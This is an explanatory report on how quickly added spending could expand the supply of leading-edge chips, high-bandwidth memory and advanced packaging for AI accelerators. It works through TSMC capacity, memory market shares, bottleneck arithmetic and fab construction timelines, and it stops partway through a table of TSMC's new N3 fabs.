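# How fast extra money can expand the supply of leading-edge chips, high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging

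## What an AI chip is made of, who makes the parts, and what supply elasticity means

An AI accelerator is a chip package built to train and run artificial-intelligence models. Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) are the best-known examples. A current accelerator, though usually called a chip, contains more than a hundred pieces of silicon from several companies' factories. Three of its ingredients are scarce: processor chips made on the newest manufacturing processes, stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and the advanced packaging that joins the two.

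AI chips are still scarce despite a very large rise in spending. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026), an analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis, argued in March that the big cloud companies would spend still more on computing if they could buy enough silicon. Whether more money would produce more silicon, and how soon, depends on how the parts fit together, how few companies make them and how long each company needs to make more.

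### From blank wafer to finished package

Nvidia's Rubin, the successor to Blackwell, is a convenient example for tracing how an AI accelerator is made. Rubin was still new in 2026, and Chiam and colleagues expected more Blackwell than Rubin chips to ship that year.

Production begins with a wafer, a blank disc of silicon 300 millimetres across. The industry measures the capacity of a fab, or chip factory, in wafer starts per month, meaning the number of wafers that enter production. TSMC, a Taiwanese company that manufactures chips to other firms' designs, makes Rubin's processor in its own fab using a process called N3P, one of its N3 or "3-nanometre" family. These names label generations of technology and no longer measure anything on the chip. N3 and the newer N2 are the leading-edge nodes of 2026. Over several months, machines build transistors and wiring on the wafer layer by layer.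 The finest layers need extreme ultraviolet lithography (EUV) machines, which only the Dutch company ASML supplies. TSMC or a contractor then tests the wafer and cuts it into separate chips, or dies. The yield is the share of dies that work.

A Rubin package has two large compute dies that do the arithmetic and smaller dies beside them that handle input and output. Together these are called the logic dies, to distinguish them from memory. Each compute die is close to the largest area that a lithography machine can expose at once, about 26 by 33 millimetres.

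The memory comes from other fabs. HBM consists of stacked dies of DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers, with wiring that runs vertically through them. Rubin carries eight stacks of HBM4, the current generation, with twelve DRAM dies in each and 288 gigabytes in all. A base die at the bottom of each stack connects the DRAM dies to the GPU. Samsung makes its HBM4 base dies on its own 4-nanometre process, according to *삼성전자, 2Q HBM 점유율 21%→33% '껑충'* (박, 2026), a Korean news report on the HBM market.

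Memory sits close to the processor so that data can move between them quickly. An HBM4 stack has 2,048 data connections, and Chiam and colleagues say Nvidia was aiming for about 11 gigabits per second on each. At that rate, one stack can move about 2.8 terabytes per second, and eight can move more than 22. The target also reduces the usable supply, because memory makers found it hard to reach that speed at acceptable yields, and slower stacks don't increase the number of Rubins if Nvidia won't accept them.

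An ordinary circuit board's wiring is too coarse for that many connections, so the logic dies and HBM stacks sit side by side on an interposer, a thin layer that carries very dense wiring between them. In the version that Nvidia adopted with Blackwell, small silicon bridges inside the interposer carry the densest links. The interposer sits on a substrate, a larger laminated board with coarser wiring that brings in power and spreads the tiny contacts out to a spacing that a server's circuit board can match. TSMC calls the whole method CoWoS, for chip on wafer on substrate, which is the order of assembly. Different companies can carry out the two stages. *AI Compute Boom Propels Foundry 2.0 Market to USD 360 billion* (Zeng, 2026), a release from the market-research firm IDC, reports that TSMC's shortage of CoWoS capacity has pushed on-substrate work and wafer testing towards ASE, a Taiwanese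 OSAT (a contract company that packages and tests chips).

After a final test, the package is an accelerator, but it is of little use alone. Nvidia's Vera processor, which works alongside Rubin in the same rack, is also made entirely from N3P wafers, and the NVLink 6 switches that connect the accelerators use N3 too. Each Vera has 1,536 gigabytes of conventional memory, three times as much as its predecessor. An order for Rubin racks therefore uses leading-edge wafers and DRAM both in the accelerators and in the parts around them.

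### Who makes the parts

TSMC's only competitors in leading-edge logic are Samsung and Intel, and neither is close to it in making accelerators. Chiam and colleagues list current or upcoming designs from Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon and Meta, and each uses TSMC's N3 process for at least part of its silicon. Samsung has won some work, including a share of Tesla's AI chips and an inference chip for Nvidia.

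Published market shares understate TSMC's position at the leading edge because they rarely separate it from older processes. In March, Zeng forecast that TSMC would take 44% of the 2026 market for foundries, which make chips for other companies. That market includes cheap chips made on decades-old processes, where TSMC has many rivals. The forecast may also be out of date. TSMC's quarterly results and its fourth-quarter guidance add up to about $176 billion for the year. That is nearly half of the $360 billion IDC expected for a broader market, which includes packaging companies and the non-memory chips that firms such as Intel make for themselves. TSMC's own accounts better show how much of its business is at the leading edge. In the third quarter of 2026, N3 brought in 33% of its wafer revenue and N2 another 8%, according to 张 in *台积电法说会*, a Chinese report and transcript of the company's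 October earnings call.

A market share for CoWoS is less informative, because CoWoS is TSMC's own method. Buyers need to know how much equivalent packaging they can get from other companies. Besides ASE, the alternatives include Amkor, an American OSAT that has packaged Nvidia accelerators, and Intel, which offers a rival method called EMIB. Google and Amazon have begun to adopt EMIB for some of their designs.

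The memory figures are firmer, though all are estimates by market-research firms. Counterpoint Research compiled the HBM shares that 박 reports, and Jie (2026), in *Samsung narrows HBM gap with SK hynix*, gives the same 33% for Samsung. For DRAM as a whole, TrendForce's and Counterpoint's estimates for the third quarter of 2026 agree to within half a percentage point. 박 (2026) reports TrendForce's in *3분기 D램 매출 24.5% 증가…삼성 1위 수성·SK 43% 성장*, and the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026) reports Counterpoint's in *全球DRAM市场营收同比暴增369%*.

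| Market | Period | Shares of revenue | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundry, all processes | 2026, forecast in March | TSMC 44% | IDC (Zeng) |
| HBM | Second quarter of 2026 | SK hynix 50%, Samsung 33%, Micron 18% | Counterpoint (박) |
| DRAM, including HBM | Third quarter of 2026 | Samsung 37.8%, SK hynix 28.7%, Micron 20.6% | TrendForce (박) |
| DRAM, including HBM | Third quarter of 2026 | Samsung 38%, SK hynix 29%, Micron 21%, CXMT 9% | Counterpoint (凤凰网) |

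*The HBM shares add up to 101% because of rounding.*

The same three companies, two Korean and one American, supply nearly all HBM and about 87% of all DRAM. The fourth company, CXMT, is Chinese. The ranking of the three in HBM was changing quickly. In the second quarter of 2025, SK hynix had 64% of HBM revenue and Samsung had 15%. By the third quarter of 2026, Samsung may have taken the lead. The investment firm Bernstein estimated its HBM revenue at $8.7 billion, against $7.6 billion for SK hynix. The estimate, reported in 권 (2026), *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석*, is based on Korean export statistics by region, not on the companies' accounts.

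Revenue shares are also an imperfect guide to how much memory each company supplies. HBM4 sells for more than the older HBM3E, so a company that moves to it early gains revenue share even if it ships no more bits. This probably explains part of Samsung's rise. TrendForce said in June that SK hynix had trouble with signal timing in its HBM4, which delayed its customer's approval and led SK hynix to switch some capacity to conventional memory. Measured in bits, the bank UBS expects Samsung's share to be 41% in 2027 and SK hynix's to be 39%.

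With so few suppliers, a buyer with money to spend cannot add capacity by finding another vendor. The money can expand supply only through the investment plans of TSMC or one of three memory makers, and those plans take time to carry out.

### Lead time and supply elasticity

Lead time is the time from a firm decision or order to output or delivery that a customer can use, which comes later than the opening of a building or the first test wafer. In October 2026, for example, TSMC said that it would add another N3 fab in Tainan, with volume production in the first half of 2028, 14 to 20 months after the announcement. The lead time from the decision is longer, by however much planning came between the decision and the announcement. Full output takes longer still, because a new line needs time to climb from first production to its planned volume, a period called the ramp.

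Lead times add up when one step has to wait for another. For example, TSMC cannot install tools (manufacturing machines) until it has a cleanroom, the dust-controlled floor of a fab. When steps can run at the same time, as when a company orders tools while builders are still at work, the total lead time is that of the slower step.

Supply elasticity measures how much output responds. Economists define it as a ratio:

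supply elasticity = percentage change in output ÷ percentage change in the price or spending that caused it

If a 10% rise in spending leads to 10% more output, the supply elasticity is 1. If it leads to 1% more, the elasticity is 0.1. Because chips have long lead times, their elasticity is meaningful only with a date by which the extra output is measured.

Elasticity depends on how long after a spending increase it is measured, as a hypothetical example shows. TSMC's 2026 budget for capital expenditure (capex, meaning buildings and machines) was $60 billion to $64 billion. Suppose a chipmaker with a budget of that size raises it by 10%, or about $6 billion a year, and keeps it there, and that its fabs currently make 100,000 wafers a month. Six months later, the cleanrooms are still full and the new tools are still on order, but small repairs and adjustments have raised output to 100,200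 wafers a month. That is a gain of 0.2%, so the elasticity is 0.02. After four years, a new fab that the company would not otherwise have built is running, and output is 106,000 wafers a month instead of the 100,000 it would have been without the extra money. That is a gain of 6%, so the elasticity is 0.6.

The baseline for this comparison is what the company would have made without the extra money, which may differ from what it makes today. TSMC was already adding fabs in 2026, so wafers from those fabs do not count as a response to money that arrives later.

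Higher prices and higher spending also affect output differently. A higher selling price raises output only if the producer chooses to invest the proceeds, while extra spending buys fewer machines when machine prices rise. Both spending and machine prices rose in 2026. In TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), chief executive C.C. Wei gave rising tool prices as the second reason for the company's larger budget, after stronger demand.

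The DRAM market is an example of output that barely grew as prices rose. Counterpoint estimates that revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 369% higher than a year earlier, while shipments in bits grew by only about 4%. If the 4% covers the same twelve months, the average price per bit rose by about 350%, and the ratio of output growth to price growth is roughly 0.01. However, Counterpoint does not give the base period, and the 4% may be growth on the previous quarter. In that case, TrendForce's estimate that revenue rose 24.5% over the quarter would imply a price rise of about 20% and a ratio of 0.2. Neither ratio is a clean elasticity, because some of the added bits came from investments that memory makers made before prices rose sharply. Counterpoint expects the main new memory fabs to start production only in 2028.

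### The scarcest part sets the output

An accelerator with seven of its eight HBM stacks is not seven-eighths of a product. The parts go together in fixed proportions, so the number of finished accelerators depends on whichever part runs out first:

accelerators = the smallest of (logic supply ÷ logic per chip), (HBM supply ÷ HBM per chip) and (packaging supply ÷ packaging per chip)

Here "chip" means one finished accelerator. Take one that needs two compute dies, eight HBM stacks and one place on a packaging line, and suppose these round numbers for a month's supply:

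| Part | Monthly supply | Needed per accelerator | Accelerators possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good compute dies | 1,000,000 | 2 | 500,000 |
| HBM stacks | 3,600,000 | 8 | 450,000 |
| Packaging places | 480,000 | 1 | 480,000 |

HBM limits output to 450,000 accelerators. A funder who pays for 10% more compute dies gets no more accelerators, because there is no memory for the extra dies. Paying for 10% more HBM provides enough memory for 495,000, but packaging capacity limits output to 480,000, a gain of 6.7%. To get the full 10%, the funder has to pay for both more HBM and more packaging.

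Inventories weaken the rule for a while, since a company can package dies that it stored earlier. Over a year or more the rule holds well, provided that the amounts needed per accelerator are up to date. These change with every generation. Rubin has 50% more HBM capacity than the original Blackwell, and Chiam and colleagues expect Rubin Ultra to have about four times as much as Rubin. Much of the 50% increase came from taller stacks, with twelve layers of DRAM instead of eight. Counting stacks would miss this, so forecasters should count bits or DRAM dies. Packaging needs change too, because TSMC can cut fewer interposers from each wafer as the interposers get larger.

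The amounts also differ from one design to another. Chiam and colleagues estimated that if TSMC used a quarter of the 437,000 N3 wafers meant for smartphones in 2026 for accelerators instead, it could make about 0.7 million more Rubins or about 1.5 million more of Google's TPU v7. That is some 6 Rubins or 14 TPUs per wafer. The Rubin figure looks low, because a wafer has room for about 60 dies of the largest size, enough for 30 Rubins before any losses. Defects explain part of the difference, and the Vera processors and switches that go with each Rubin may explain more, but the estimate is rough. It also covers only logic, and Chiam and colleagues note that the extra accelerators would still need memory and packaging.

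### The tightest part in 2026

Informed observers disagreed about which of the three parts limited supply. Chiam and colleagues, writing in March, thought N3 wafers were the tightest constraint, followed by memory. They expected TSMC to run its N3 lines above their rated capacity in the second half of the year, and AI chips of all kinds to take just under 60% of N3 output in 2026 and 86% in 2027. Memory was nearly as tight, because HBM uses about three times as much wafer area per bit as conventional DRAM, and the sharp rise in conventional DRAM prices had removed the makers' reason to prefer HBM. They thought CoWoS packaging was tight but easing. TSMC had planned its packaging capacity to match its N3 output and had no reason to build more.

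Later the same month, Zeng said leading-edge wafers and advanced packaging were both in short supply. In July, Wei told analysts that TSMC's packaging capacity was "so tight that now it limits my customers' growth". He was answering a question about Intel's rival method, and he had some reason to sound relaxed about a competitor. But he welcomed outside packaging because it would help TSMC sell more wafers, which can be true only if some wafers were waiting for packaging or soon would be. On the same call, he said the gap between demand and supply at 3 nanometres and below was very big.

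The two views are more compatible than they seem. They are four months apart, and Blackwell, the larger product in 2026, needs CoWoS but uses an older process than N3. Packaging could therefore have held back Blackwell while wafers held back Rubin and the TPUs. Most likely, logic, memory and packaging were all close to their limits in 2026, and extra supply of any one would soon have run into a shortage of another.

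## Getting more wafers from existing logic fabs

The quickest way to get more logic chips is to use existing fabs. TSMC's first new N3 fab is due to start volume production in the first half of 2027. Until then, the company can run its lines harder, borrow or convert machines from older nodes, or give one customer's wafers to another. By October 2026 it was already working on all of these, so most of the resulting wafers belong in the baseline of what would be made without extra money, and any extra money would have to add to that.

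TSMC has not said how many wafers any of these methods has added. The best public evidence is its revenue by node, which gives a rough upper limit on their combined effect.

### Running lines above their rated capacity

A fab's rated capacity allows for maintenance, breakdowns and the test wafers that engineers run but never sell. Managers can exceed it for a while by postponing maintenance or running fewer test wafers. Chiam and colleagues forecast that utilisation of TSMC's N3 capacity would pass 100% in the second half of 2026, but this is hard to check because TSMC doesn't give a utilisation rate for N3 on its earnings calls.

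The busiest machine on the line sets the physical limit on a fab's output. As it nears continuous use, wafers wait longer for it. In the simplest queueing model, the average wait is proportional to u ÷ (1 − u), where u is the fraction of available time that the machine is working. Raising u from 0.90 to 0.95 adds about 6% to output but roughly doubles the wait. A wafer already takes months to finish, so longer queues delay some of the extra output beyond a one-year deadline.

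TSMC probably had little spare capacity left by mid-2026. It said in its *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that gross margin had beaten the top of its guidance by 1.2 percentage points, mainly because utilisation was higher than expected and costs had fallen. A quarter later, it described utilisation as only "slightly higher". Both statements cover the whole company, including older nodes where demand was weaker, so the N3 lines were probably fuller than the company average.

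### Borrowing capacity from older nodes

Much of the work on an N3 wafer does not need the newest machines, although TSMC cannot make an N3 chip from start to finish on an older line. In the *Q2 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2025), Wei said that the N7, N5, N3 and N2 nodes share about 85% to 90% of their tools. He added that this overlap makes moving capacity between them much easier, though "not free".

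A chipmaker can use the overlap by sending wafers to another fab for some of their layers. Chiam and colleagues reported that TSMC was doing this to free up N3 capacity. The most likely candidates are the upper wiring layers, which are coarser than the transistors below them.

The gain from sending work to another fab depends on which machines limit the line's output. Suppose an N3 line's wiring tools can handle 100,000 wafers a month and its EUV machines 104,000. Sending a tenth of the wiring work elsewhere would let the wiring tools handle about 111,000, but the EUV machines would limit the line's output to 104,000. Each transfer also takes time, and engineers have to check that the second fab's work matches the first's.

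TSMC also shares capacity across whole nodes. In July 2025, Wei said that N7 lines were supporting N5 because N5 capacity was too tight, while TSMC was converting N5 capacity to N3. Spare time on N7 machines can therefore increase N3 output. In its 2026 earnings calls, TSMC described "flexible capacity support" among the three nodes. This probably includes the layer transfers that Chiam and colleagues describe, so estimating the two separately risks counting the same wafers twice.

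Both methods need spare capacity on older lines, but Wei described capacity at N7 and every newer node as very tight even in 2025. TSMC also plans to close two old fabs that use smaller wafers and use the space to support leading-edge products. It has not said how much output that will add or when.

### Converting N5 tools to N3

Conversion goes further than sharing, because TSMC re-equips part of an N5 line to make N3 wafers instead. The practice dates from at least 2024. In TSMC's *Q1 2024 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2024), chief financial officer Wendell Huang expected conversion to reduce gross margin by 1 to 2 percentage points in the second half of that year. TSMC's guidance at the time was for quarterly revenue of about $20 billion, so the reduction comes to $200 million to $400 million a quarter. A transcript of the next call, Statementdog's *台積電 ADR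 (TSM) 2024 Q2 法說會逐字稿*, again lists conversion among the costs reducing margin. Calculating a cost per wafer would also require a wafer count. These figures probably leave out much of the spending on new machines, which accountants spread over later years.

To convert an N5 line to N3, TSMC has to buy or modify the 10% to 15% of tools that the two nodes do not share. The converted line also makes fewer wafers than it did before, because an N3 wafer goes through more steps than an N5 wafer.

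The lost N5 wafers may matter more, because Nvidia's Blackwell uses 4NP, a member of the N5 family. Converting a line to N3 too early would therefore produce more Rubins but fewer Blackwells. In July 2025, TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, expected AI products to move from 4-nanometre to 3-nanometre processes over the next two years. If he is right, conversion will reduce accelerator output least from about mid-2027, when few customers will still want Blackwell.

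N3's below-average gross margin has become less of an obstacle. TSMC's Huang said in 2024 that N3 would need 10 to 12 quarters to reach the company's average, compared with 8 to 10 for N5 and N7. In April 2026, TSMC expected N3 to pass the average in the second half of the year.

How much N5 capacity remains to convert is unclear. In July 2025, Goldman Sachs analyst Bruce Lu suggested the conversion was mostly done. Wei replied that it would continue, and 张's transcript shows it was still under way in October 2026.

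### Raising productivity

A fab can also get more wafers from the same machines by cutting idle time, speeding up maintenance or shortening individual steps. Huang said in July 2025, when asked about the benefits of using AI in TSMC's operations, that a 1% productivity gain would be worth $1 billion. That is close to 1% of the company's annual revenue at the time. He was illustrating the company's scale and did not say TSMC had achieved such a gain.

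An extra 1% of N3 output would be roughly 11,000 wafers a year, enough for 70,000 Rubins at the rate implied by Chiam and colleagues' estimates. They put smartphone makers' N3 orders at 437,000 wafers in 2026. Those orders fall within the roughly 40% of output that AI does not take, so total N3 output must be at least about 1.1 million wafers a year, or some 90,000 a month. The extra 1% would be a useful gain from existing fabs, but it has to come from the machines that limit the line. TSMC also has good reason to pursue it without outside money.

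### How much the existing fabs have added

The table below multiplies TSMC's total revenue by its published percentages. The figures for each node are slightly too high because the node percentages are shares of wafer revenue alone. HPC (high-performance computing) is TSMC's category for AI accelerators and other processors, including those in ordinary servers and PCs. The third-quarter node shares in 张's transcript match those in 박 (2026), *TSMC, 3분기 순이익 68.7% 증가…6분기 연속 사상 최대*.

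| Approximate revenue, 2026 | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| N2 | None reported | $1.2 billion | $3.7 billion |
| N3 | $9.0 billion | $12.1 billion | $15.4 billion |
| N5 | $12.9 billion | $13.3 billion | $13.1 billion |
| N7 | $4.7 billion | $4.4 billion | $4.7 billion |
| HPC, all nodes | $21.9 billion | $26.5 billion | $31.8 billion |
| Smartphones, all nodes | $9.3 billion | $8.8 billion | $9.8 billion |

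N3 revenue rose by about 70% in two quarters, before any of the new N3 fabs had opened, while N5 revenue hardly changed. Conversion would produce this pattern. But N3 wafer output grew by at most 70%, and probably by much less. The revenue increase also reflects prices, the mix of customers, the timing of shipments and tools that TSMC had installed earlier.

Combining revenue from N3 and N5 removes much of the effect of conversion between them, and the total rose by about 30% over the two quarters. An analyst on the July call quoted a TSMC chart showing the two nodes' combined capacity growing by 25% a year from 2022 to 2027, and Wei said the figure was now higher. But at 25% a year, capacity would grow by only about 12% in two quarters, so prices, customer mix and higher utilization probably account for much of the 30%.

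A lack of money isn't limiting these methods. TSMC ended September with about $126 billion in cash and marketable securities, and Wei told analysts in July that the company was doing "everything we can, wherever we can, however we can". An outside funder could perhaps pay for a few more converted tools or extra engineers. A gain of a few per cent in N3 output within a year is a reasonable guess, and no published figure supports a larger one.

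### Taking wafers from phone and PC makers

Reallocating wafers can increase the supply of accelerators more than getting extra wafers from existing fabs can, but it doesn't increase total wafer output. For example, TSMC could give Nvidia N3 wafers that would otherwise go to a phone maker.

Chiam and colleagues forecast that AI's share of N3 output will rise from just under 60% in 2026 to 86% in 2027, partly through new output and partly through output taken from other customers. "AI" here includes the central processors and networking chips that work alongside accelerators. Most of the remaining N3 output goes to phones and PCs.

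To separate new output from wafers taken from other customers, suppose N3 output is 100 units in 2026, with 60 going to AI and 40 to other customers, and grows by 20% in 2027. AI would then get 103 units and other customers 17. AI's gain of 43 would consist of 20 units of new output and 23 that previously went to other customers. If output did not grow, AI would gain 26 units, all from other customers. Chiam and colleagues attribute part of the shift to phone makers' existing plans to move to N2, so some of these customers would not lose out.

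Besides moving 25% of the smartphone makers' 2026 wafers to AI, they modelled a smaller transfer of 5%:

| Smartphone wafers moved | Number of wafers | Extra Rubins | Or extra TPU v7s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 21,850 | About 0.1 million (4.6 per wafer) | About 0.3 million (13.7 per wafer) |
| 25% | 109,250 | About 0.7 million (6.4 per wafer) | About 1.5 million (13.7 per wafer) |

The two Rubin rates differ only because of rounding. If the 0.1 million in the first row was 0.14 million before rounding, that row also gives 6.4 Rubins per wafer. The larger transfer would increase the N3 wafers available for AI by about 17% at most, and the smaller one by about 3%. At eight stacks each, 0.7 million extra Rubins would also need 5.6 million stacks of HBM4, which memory makers could supply only by converting ordinary DRAM lines or building new ones.

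### Why the Rubin estimate looks low

A wafer has room for the compute dies of about 30 Rubins, far more than the six or so in the estimate. That count comes from a common approximation for a round wafer:

dies per wafer ≈ πd² ÷ 4S − πd ÷ √(2S)

Here d is the wafer's diameter and S is the area of one die. The second term allows for dies lost at the curved edge. With d at 300 millimetres and S at the maximum of 858 square millimetres, the formula gives 82.4 − 22.8, or about 60 dies. At 6.4 Rubins per wafer, TSMC would get only about 13 good compute dies out of 60, a yield of 21%.

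Defects probably explain part of the gap. If they fall at random, the share of dies with no defect is e^(−AD), where A is the die's area in square centimetres and D is the number of defects per square centimetre. Assuming D is 0.1, 42% of the dies would be flawless, or about 25 dies, enough for 12 to 13 Rubins. Nvidia may also be able to sell some imperfect dies with the faulty sections switched off, which would raise the number.

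The other chips in a Rubin system, such as Vera processors and NVLink switches, could account for the rest of the gap if the reallocation estimate includes them, as the figures for AI's share of N3 do. At a 42% yield, they would have to use about as much wafer area per Rubin as the two compute dies do, which is possible because some of them are large. However, Chiam and colleagues describe the freed wafers as going to accelerators and do not specify which dies they count, so the gap remains unexplained. If the wafers went only to compute dies, the 25% transfer could produce nearly 1.4 million Rubins at the same assumed yield, about twice the published figure.

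### How much TSMC reallocated in 2026

Chiam and colleagues expected wafers to become available because higher memory costs would raise phone prices and reduce sales. In March, phone makers were still ordering for slight growth, while early signs pointed to a fall of more than 10%. Fewer N3 wafers would be freed if sales fell mainly for cheaper phones, which are less likely to use N3. In April, Wei said that high-end phones were holding up better than the rest of the market.

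Smartphones fell from 26% of TSMC's revenue in the first quarter of 2026 to 21% in the third, mostly because HPC revenue grew faster. Smartphone revenue rose by about 6% over that period, while HPC revenue rose by about 46%.

Phone makers' use of N3 could have fallen despite these totals, because the totals include N2, which was starting up with both phone and HPC customers. If none of the third quarter's $3.7 billion in N2 revenue came from phones, phone revenue from N3 and older nodes rose by about 5%. It fell by about 15% if half of the N2 revenue came from phones, and by about 35% if all of it did. These estimates combine N3 with all older nodes and measure revenue, so they cannot show how many N3 wafers moved away from phones.

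Supply-chain reports are no more precise. In *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight*, Chen (2026) cited unnamed sources in September who said that Nvidia and Apple still dominated TSMC's advanced capacity and that Annapurna, Amazon's chip-design company, had received more N3 capacity. Those wafers could have come from a phone maker, another AI customer or an increase in output. Apple's position at least suggests that phone and PC chips had not lost most of their N3 supply by then.

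A buyer with more money cannot simply outbid phone makers for wafers. Chiam and colleagues describe TSMC as a "kingmaker" that gives AI customers clear priority, partly because their larger chips and more complex packaging bring in more revenue. TSMC denied in April that it favoured some customers over others. In July, Wei ruled out raising prices four- or fivefold, which would force customers out of the market. He said TSMC was working with customers to balance wafers among central processors, GPUs and other accelerators. If one AI company gets more wafers, they may therefore come from another AI company's supply, or from the supply for the central processors that its own accelerators need.

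## Building a new leading-edge fab

Existing fabs can supply only a few per cent more N3 wafers, so a larger increase needs new buildings. In April 2026, TSMC's Wei gave the rule of thumb that a new fab takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to ramp up, and said there are "No shortcuts" (Nenni 2026, *TSMC to Elon Musk*). By this rule, money committed in December 2026 would bring the first production wafers between late 2028 and late 2029, and full output between late 2029 and late 2031.

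Wei did not say when the two to three years begin. They could start when the company decides to build, applies for permits or breaks ground, and the starting point can change the total by a year or more. In July he gave a longer figure of five to seven years, but according to TSMC's transcript, that figure includes developing a new process, such as the planned A14 node, as well as building and ramping up the capacity. A funder who wants more N3 wafers does not have to wait for a new process.

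### The stages of construction

Chipmakers rarely publish their schedules stage by stage. Apart from the American permit times, the durations below are rough estimates for a large fab.

A new fab needs a suitable site, permits, power and water. The ground must be stable enough for lithography, which vibration from traffic can disturb, and the supply of electricity and water must be large and steady. If a site lacks these supplies, the local utility may have to build a substation or a pipeline, which can take longer than building the fab. On a prepared site in a science park, this stage may take only a few months.

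Permits are a bigger problem in the United States. They can take 12 to 18 months for a large fab, according to a 2017 report by a presidential advisory council, cited in *Streamlining the Permitting Process for Fab Construction* by CSIS, a Washington think tank. CSIS's *What Environmental Regulations Mean for Fab Construction* reports that Clean Air Act permits were the main obstacle, partly because a company needs one before it can start building. It also warned in 2022 that federally subsidized fabs might face a second environmental review, but Congress exempted many of them in 2024.

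Building the foundations and shell (the structure and outer walls, without the equipment inside) takes roughly 8 to 12 months. The cleanroom floor is usually a thick concrete slab full of holes, so that air can flow down through it and carry dust away. Pumps, pipes and electrical equipment fill the level below. The structure is much heavier than an ordinary factory's, to keep vibration from reaching the tools.

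**Cleanroom.** Crews then spend about 4 to 8 months fitting ceiling filters, sealing surfaces and adjusting the airflow, temperature and humidity.

**Utility connections.** Each tool needs power, cooling water, vacuum and exhaust, and many also need several gases and chemicals. Crews run most of the pipes and cables to a tool's position before the tool arrives, then make the final connections. The work takes perhaps 6 to 12 months, much of it during tool installation. Semiconductor Digest, a trade magazine, describes a fab with 40,000 square metres of cleanroom and 2,000 tools, each with about 50 connections. That makes 100,000 connections, although the magazine gives the total as "over 50,000". To make 100,000 in eight months, crews would have to finish more than 400 a day.

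**Handover.** Before tools can go in, the builders have to show that the room is clean enough and that the gas and water lines are free of contamination and leaks. They usually hand over one section at a time. Each section takes a few weeks to test, and if it fails, they have to clean and measure it again.

### What more money can speed up

Builders can overlap many of these stages, and some respond to money much better than others:

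| Stage | What can happen at the same time | What extra money can do |
|---|---|---|
| Site and permits | Design and early tool orders | Buy and prepare land in advance, but not shorten a legal review period |
| Foundations and shell | Making pipework and cleanroom panels off site | Pay for night shifts and prefabricated parts, though concrete still needs time to harden |
| Cleanroom | Finishing other parts of the shell | Add crews, until there is no room for more |
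| Utility connections | Installing tools in finished sections | Prefabricate pipe assemblies and hire specialists, if any are free |
| Handover | Work on later sections | Very little, because the tests have to follow the work |

Overlapping the stages of construction can shorten the time needed to build a fab. Suppose the shell takes 10 months, the cleanroom 6, and installing and connecting the tools 8. Done one after another, they take 24 months. If cleanroom crews start two months before the shell is finished, and tool installation begins three months before the cleanroom is finished, the total falls to 19 months.

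Now suppose that night shifts cut the time to build the shell from 10 months to 8. The fab can open in month 17, but only if the tools also arrive two months sooner. If they cannot arrive before month 11, as in the original schedule, the fab still opens in month 19. A funder should therefore check how soon the tools can arrive before paying for faster construction.

Building shells before customers order the chips can save more time. In the same example, a company with an empty shell could start on the cleanroom at once and open the fab after 11 months instead of 19. The company has to pay for a building it may not need for years, but outside money could cover that risk. Building only the shell early costs much less than also buying the tools early, because tools make up most of the cost of a leading-edge fab.

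Careful planning can also save time. Exyte's *Challenges and opportunities in semiconductor fab planning and construction* recommends "virtual commissioning", which means building a detailed digital model of the plant before construction starts. Engineers can then find clashes, such as two pipes in the same place, while they are still cheap to fix. Exyte designs and builds fabs, so it has a commercial interest in the idea. The consulting firm McKinsey, which sells advice to chipmakers, lists more prefabrication and better scheduling among its remedies in *Semiconductor fabs*.

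### How construction times differ between countries

The broadest comparison comes from VerWey (2021), in *No Permits, No Fabs*, a study for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. It covers about 635 fabs built between 1990 and 2020 and measures the time from the start of construction to the start of production. These are the averages that Tom's Hardware's *U.S. chip fab construction is among the slowest in the world* reports from it, with the months added:

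| Place | Average time, 1990–2020 |
|---|---|
| Japan | 584 days (19 months) |
| South Korea | 620 days (20 months) |
| Taiwan | 654 days (21 months) |
| All fabs | 682 days (22 months) |
| Europe and the Middle East | 690 days (23 months) |
| China | 701 days (23 months) |
| United States | 736 days (24 months) |
| Southeast Asia | 781 days (26 months) |

Most of these fabs were smaller and simpler than a leading-edge fab of 2026, which may be why even the slower averages are close to the bottom of Wei's two-to-three-year range. The figures also exclude time spent on permits before construction.

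A newer comparison from Exyte includes permits and design. Semiconductor Digest reports that Exyte executive Herbert Blaschitz put the time to the start of wafer production at 38 months in the United States and 34 in Europe, compared with about 20 for a very large fab in Taiwan. Tom's Hardware's *Building a chipmaking fab in the US costs twice as much* gives 19 months for Taiwan, also from Exyte.

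The Taiwanese figure is probably shorter than the time a typical fab there would take. It comes from Blaschitz's example of a single project, which had an American owner and so was not one of TSMC's. Even including permits and design, that project took slightly less time than VerWey's average for Taiwan, which excludes them.

The United States is less than 3 months slower than Taiwan in VerWey's averages but 18 months slower in Exyte's comparison. Much of the difference comes from the period covered. American fabs took about 675 days on average in the 1990s and 2000s, but 918 days in the 2010s, when Taiwanese fabs took 642. That gap of about 9 months is half of Exyte's figure, and slower permits and design could explain the rest.

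Reports of Blaschitz's comparison give different reasons for the slower pace of American construction. Tom's Hardware blames permits and the lack of round-the-clock work, while TechSpot mainly blames inexperience. McKinsey also points to inexperience, noting that before the current boom the United States had gone more than 20 years without large-scale fab construction, and few of its builders knew how to do it. A funder can pay for night shifts immediately, but a workforce gains experience only by building fabs, so American projects may speed up as crews move from one fab to the next.

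Location also affects how much capacity a given sum buys. Blaschitz said that construction costs about twice as much in the United States as in Taiwan, while tools cost about the same. A hypothetical fab that costs $20 billion in Taiwan, including $5 billion for the building, would cost $25 billion in the United States because the building would cost $10 billion. The same money would buy 20% less capacity there, and that capacity would arrive later.

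### Testing the rule on TSMC's new N3 fabs

TSMC has four new N3 fabs on the way. This is unusual. Wei said in October that the company normally stops adding capacity to a node once it reaches its target. Most of the dates below come from Wei's remarks in April (quoted by Nenni) and October (transcribed by 张). The announcement dates for Arizona and Japan come from TSMC's statements at the time.

| Fab | Decision made public | Construction | Tool installation | Start of volume production |
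|---|---|---|---|---|
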